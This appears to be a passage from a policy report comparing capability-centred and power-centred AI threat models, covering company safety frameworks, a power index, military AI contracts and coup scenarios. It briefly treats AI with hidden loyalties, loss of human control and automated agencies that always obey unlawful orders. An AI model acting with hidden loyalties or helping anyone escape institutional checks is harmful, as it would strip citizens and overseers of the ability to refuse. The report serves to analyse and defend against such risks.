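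The tests may also overstate how often models refuse users in practice. Each request was a single message, so a persistent user might get further. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and switching it on made refusals less common in a preliminary check on eight models.

### An index of power over AI

Studies of chats and refusals provide little evidence about who controls AI. The proposed AI power disparity index, a composite measure, would track power among groups such as technology companies, governments, researchers and civil society. It builds on Dahl's account of power over others. For each pair of groups, A and B, it would assess A's resources, how A can use them to influence B, which of B's actions A can affect, and how likely A is to succeed. It would also assess what A would give up to make the attempt and what B would lose by refusing.

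The index is still only a design and has no scores yet. Panels of experts from the different groups would choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Anonymity should keep well-known or forceful participants from dominating, but the result could still be biased if most of the experts worked for the companies that the index is meant to monitor.

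How much a party would lose by refusing is the most promising part, because it comes closest to measuring dependence, which several scenarios share. One hospital might be able to drop its AI supplier in a week, while another would have to close if it did. Even if both paid the same price for the same software, the supplier would have far more power over the second. Most measures of market share would miss this difference.

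Combining the parts into a single score could hide the same information. Suppose a company scores 80 out of 100 for resources, 20 for its means of influence and 20 for the range of decisions it affects, an average of 40. Rivals then buy more chips, so its resources score falls to 50, while ministries come to rely on its systems, so its score for range of decisions rises to 50. The average is still 40. The index would also count only power that someone exercises, so it would leave out a ruler or company that could dominate others but hasn't tried. Publishing the parts separately would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would also require measuring what each group could do if it chose.

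### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A public dispute in early 2026 can be used to test these indicators. Anthropic sold its models to the US Department of War on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures.

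People can read this dispute in opposite ways. On one reading, a private company was telling an elected government how it could defend the country, which looks like power moving from the state to companies. On the other, the government was punishing one of the few parties able to refuse it, which looks like the removal of a check on the executive. An indicator doesn't have to settle which reading is right, but it should have recorded who could block which uses of military AI before and after the dispute, and the consequences of refusing.

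Most of the available measures would have recorded nothing. Shares of the world's chips did not change, and PowerBench tests what a model refuses, whereas these limits were in a contract. A measure of market share might have registered the lost sales, but it would not have distinguished them from sales lost to a cheaper rival. The proposed index would have captured the cost of refusing if its designers had included government suppliers.

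The last of the five claims about humans in the loop is the most relevant here, because a refusal matters only if it changes what happens. If a government can turn to k suppliers, and each independently refuses a particular use with probability r, then all of them refuse with probability

rᵏ.

If r is 50%, a single supplier blocks the use half the time, but four suppliers all refuse only 6% of the time. This complicates the advice that governments should buy AI from several providers to guard against coups. Several providers make it harder for one company to seize power through hidden loyalties, but they also make each company's refusal easier to get around. A law that bound every supplier to the same limits would avoid this problem, so the indicator should cover the law as well as the contracts.

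Punishing one supplier could also lower r for the others. The terms that other companies accept are therefore probably the most informative thing to track after the dispute. If their limits disappear from new contracts, the government has gained power even if Anthropic wins every case in court. Many of these contracts are secret, so a legislature might have to require their disclosure before anyone could track the terms.

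### Indicators that move too late

Anyone who monitors gradual disempowerment assumes that people's loss of influence will show up in the data while they can still reverse it. Suppose AI does 2% of a government's work, the share doubles every year, and the government can no longer take the work back once the share reaches 64%, in five years. An alarm set at 50% would go off only about four months before then. If the legislature needs two years to respond, the alarm has to go off at 16% or lower, when people still do most of the work and the danger is easy to dismiss.

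Early alarms are often false. If 5% of countries were heading for entrenchment, and an alarm went off in 90% of those and 20% of the rest, only 19% of the countries with an alarm would actually be heading for entrenchment. A government could sensibly respond to an alarm with cheap, reversible steps, such as publishing contracts or keeping a human team in practice, but it would need better evidence before banning a technology.

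Some indicators can improve as the danger grows. Strikes become rarer when workers are content, but also when striking has become useless. If the military and its AI suppliers have no disputes, it could be because everyone agrees on the limits or because no supplier dares to set any. Official statistics are also less trustworthy when the people they describe control the office that compiles them.

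The remedy is to test people's ability to refuse before they need to use it. An inspector could arrange for an official to reject a harmless automated decision and see whether the rejection holds. An army could check how many people would have to agree before its machines acted on an unusual order. These tests measure the ability directly, so they could reveal a loss of control while behaviour still looked normal.

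Someone would have to insist on running these forecasts and measurements even when there has been no accident. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for governments to change how they handle AI. But entrenchment might never cause an accident, and the Apex AI case doesn't include one.

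## Comparison with threat models based on AI capabilities

The leading AI companies already test what each new model can do, to find some dangers before an accident happens. Anthropic published the first framework for this testing in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. They are capability-centred threat models in practical use, so they offer a realistic standard for judging power-centred ones.

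### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies such a model to biological misuse in roughly five steps:

1. Name a harm. OpenAI tracks only "severe" harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Here the harm is a terrorist attack with a known pathogen.
2. Name the ability that would enable it, in this case guiding people through work they couldn't do alone.
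3. Set a threshold. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human intervention.
4. Test models against the threshold, both during development and before release.
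5. Require safeguards beyond it. A High model needs protection against misuse before release, and security against theft. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The last two steps worked in a recent case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires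 about 20% more computing. So a threshold can lead a company to accept a real expense. But companies can also move their thresholds, and OpenAI was already rewriting its framework that August.

### What the frameworks say about power

The main company frameworks and the EU's code of practice set no threshold for concentration of power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, comes closest. It has a threshold for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself, partly because fast progress in these fields could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

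For now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two used to. For example, if better chips and methods together used to multiply effective computing power by nine each year, they would now have to multiply it by 81.

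Beyond this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers limit what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with their models. This is very close to a safeguard against a coup by company executives. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders.

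The recommendation now applies to Anthropic itself. On 10 November 2026 the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. Outsiders can disagree with such judgements. After seeing a great deal of the company's private data, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

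OpenAI's framework has no category for power either, because of its criteria for adding categories. A risk must have a plausible cause in AI, be measurable by tests of capability, be severe, be impossible with older tools, and be either immediate or irreversible. An AI-enabled coup could meet three of these criteria fairly easily. But it wouldn't count as severe if it caused few deaths and no economic loss. Measurability is also a problem, because no test of a model closely tracks the chance of a coup. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also moves persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to measures such as limits on using the company's tools for political campaigning.

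The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes harmful manipulation. It sets a capability level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This covers one tool that a would-be ruler might use, but it doesn't cover a loyal army or a company that keeps the best systems for itself.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities. They must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only in a longer list of examples to consider. California's law on frontier AI is narrower, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people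 or does over $1 billion of damage. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any such incident.

### From a test score to an attack

The threshold for biological misuse rests on the assumption that a model with a high score would make an attack much more likely. The first part of this assumption is that the model provides uplift, the extra ability a user gains from AI compared with other sources of help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that doing better on an information task doesn't show that someone could do the laboratory work.

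*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether access to AI models helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. Researchers randomly gave about half of them access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

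The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which is suggestive but could be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the whole sequence that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Because of this, and because the models are more than a year old, the result is weak evidence about the danger from today's AI. It is much better evidence that test scores can mislead, because the models of that time already did very well on written biology tests.

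Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave most of the risk unknown. Suppose n groups a year try to carry out an attack, each has a chance s of producing the weapon, and defences fail to stop a finished weapon with probability d. The expected number of successful attacks each year is

n × s × d.

Capability tests provide evidence only about s. If AI raises s by a factor of 1.4 and nothing else changes, the risk rises by the same factor. But if experts can't agree on whether n is one or 20, their estimates of the risk will differ by a factor of 20, however good the tests are. AI could also change the other two numbers, for example by tempting more people to try or by speeding up the development of vaccines.

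Two past attacks fit the claim that the need for expertise has been a barrier to biological attacks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell ill because it had grown a harmless strain. Anthrax sent through the US mail in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who specialised in anthrax. These cases can't show how many people would attempt an attack if AI removed that barrier.

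### The same steps for a coup

An investigator could try to treat an AI-enabled coup in the same way. The harm would be a small group taking over a state and becoming impossible to remove, and the ability would be doing the work of soldiers and officials. The first problem is setting the threshold. Suppose a developer finds that its system can run a drone unit as well as human officers. One country uses the system in 5% of its units, under commanders who answer to different authorities. Another uses it in 80% of its units, all under the president's direct command. The system's test score is the same in both countries, but the danger of a coup is far greater in the second.

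The threshold therefore has to describe how the system is deployed. A legislature might, for instance, bar any one person from commanding machines that make up more than a tenth of the country's armed strength. Inspectors would count the machines, trace who can change their instructions, look for hidden loyalties and simulate unlawful orders to see how the machines respond. Tests such as PowerBench, which cover public models, would miss a system built for one army. The safeguards would be to split command among several people and to have a law that binds every supplier.

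Side by side, the two examples look like this:

| | Capability-centred: biological misuse | Power-centred: AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| What event counts as the harm? | A deliberate release of a pathogen that kills or gravely injures thousands | A small group takes control of a state and others can no longer remove it |
| What can people measure beforehand? | Test scores, novices' success in a laboratory, how easily users get round safeguards | Whom military AI obeys, how many people must approve an order, which state jobs still need people |
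| What past cases exist? | A few biological attacks, none known to have relied on AI | Hundreds of coup attempts, all of which relied on human supporters |
| What would count against the model? | Repeated trials in which novices with the best AI do no better than novices without it | Evidence that people outside the group could still stop it after machines had replaced soldiers and officials |
| Who can act on it? | The developer, before release, as well as laboratories' suppliers and health agencies | Legislatures, courts, armies and government buyers, with help from developers |

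The biological model has its biggest advantage in the first row, because doctors would recognise a deadly outbreak within weeks, whereas citizens could argue for years about whether they had lost power for good. The coup model is easier to test against past cases.

Capability-based and power-centred threat models both become harder to test towards the end of the causal chain. Researchers can repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of AI models, but they can't run an experiment on how many terrorists would use them. An army can test whether its machines refuse an unlawful order, but nobody can test whether a regime served by such machines would last for 50 years.

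### More deployment, same model

A power shift can also happen while AI capabilities stay exactly the same. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs ten agencies to cooperate. If people run an agency, there is a 50% chance that they successfully stall the order. With independent decisions in all ten, the order has about a 0.1% chance of getting through. The government then automates the agencies one at a time, using a system that always complies. The president's chance doubles with each agency:

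| Agencies still run by people | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The second and last rows describe the same system, with the same test scores. A developer that checked it before its first sale and found no dangerous capability would have been right about the model, but the president would still have gained the power to cancel elections. Real officials watch what other agencies do, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but automation would still remove people who might refuse. RAND's planned agency audits of new models would have to be repeated whenever an organisation gave an old model more work.

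*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that fairly limited systems can be hard to control once organisations use them widely or connect them to important decisions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly class concentration of power as a systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into economies and governments, even if no single system behaves badly.

Some power-centred scenarios need new capabilities. A handful of company insiders could hardly overthrow a government with the same chatbot that everyone else uses. A threshold for automated AI research is a sensible early warning of such a takeover, because beyond it a small lead could start to grow quickly.

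### Models that combine the two

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula from national security that can hold both kinds of scenario:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology or institutions that let a threat succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. For biological misuse, the formula includes the attackers' intentions and the state of the defences, which capability tests leave out. For a coup, vulnerability would include the absence of anyone who could refuse an order. Because the formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, a country that can't keep powerful AI away from plotters can still reduce the risk by strengthening its institutions.

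The three factors are hard to separate in a coup, though. A ruler who replaces soldiers with loyal machines gains strength, removes a defence and makes the result harder to reverse, all at once. If each factor doubles, the risk rises eightfold, but an analyst who looked only at the ruler's strength would expect it to double. The Federation recognises a version of this problem for AI takeover, where weak oversight can turn an AI system into a threat. The same applies to a human ruler who commands the forces meant to prevent a coup.

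*Converging Risks* lists concentration of power among the worries of people who expect AI to become highly autonomous or superhuman, and contrasts them with people who see AI as a normal technology. That division seems too neat because, in the example of the ten agencies, ordinary software spreads through ordinary ministries. The Federation's recommendations fit the example better because they include governing both the models and how institutions use AI.

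A different way to combine the scenarios is to consider harms together. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment. He also argues that these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. For example, people who have lost their jobs may depend on the state for income, surveillance may make it risky for them to protest, and disinformation may stop them from agreeing on whom to protest against.

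If this is right, testing each danger against its own threshold could miss the catastrophe. Suppose a framework sets the threshold for any single harm at a score of 100. Four harms that score 30 each would all fall below it, and even their sum of 120 would understate the total harm if interactions between them added another 200. But an analyst would have to measure those interactions, and the result could depend on how they divided up the harms. Bales accepts that the division is partly a matter of what is useful, and argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

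Bales also assumes that no single actor will be able to defy the united opposition of the rest of the world in the coming decades. The model therefore fits a country's slide into dictatorship through several crises better than one state's domination of the world.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, uses a method it calls failure-mode analysis, which involves tracing the steps from a first failure to a permanent loss and examining which barrier could stop each one. Evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the next. In the sudden version, something harmful happens and spreads, and attempts to intervene and then to recover fail. In the gradual version, authority passes to AI systems, people's influence erodes, and the realistic ways of restoring it disappear.

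On this analysis, concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe, which seems correct. Pettit would still object to unchecked power, but something can be wrong without being a permanent loss for humanity. The analysis also doesn't assume that the wide spread of AI is safe, since many owners of powerful systems may be harder to oversee than a few. It applies the same standard to capability-centred models, because a dangerous ability is only one step towards catastrophe. But the method assigns no probabilities, so it can show which steps lack evidence but not which scenario deserves more money or attention.

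### When one safeguard weakens another

The case for starting with capabilities is mostly practical. A single company can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, without waiting for a legislature or for agreement on a theory of power. Astra shows that the results can change what the company does. Many different attackers would need the same ability, so one safeguard can stop all of them.

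Power-centred models are most useful when the main risk comes from the people in charge of the safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the argument depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees them. These arrangements make sense for stopping a terrorist from misusing a model, but they offer much less protection against misuse by a chief executive.

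The two approaches can lead to opposite recommendations. Withholding a model that could help to make a pathogen protects the public from misuse, but it leaves the model's other abilities in the hands of a few insiders, and such exclusive access is the danger in the coup scenario. Releasing the model to everyone would end the exclusive access but bring back the biological risk. A government that orders a company to withhold a model should therefore also limit what the company's staff can do with it, and give outside inspectors access to the records of its use.
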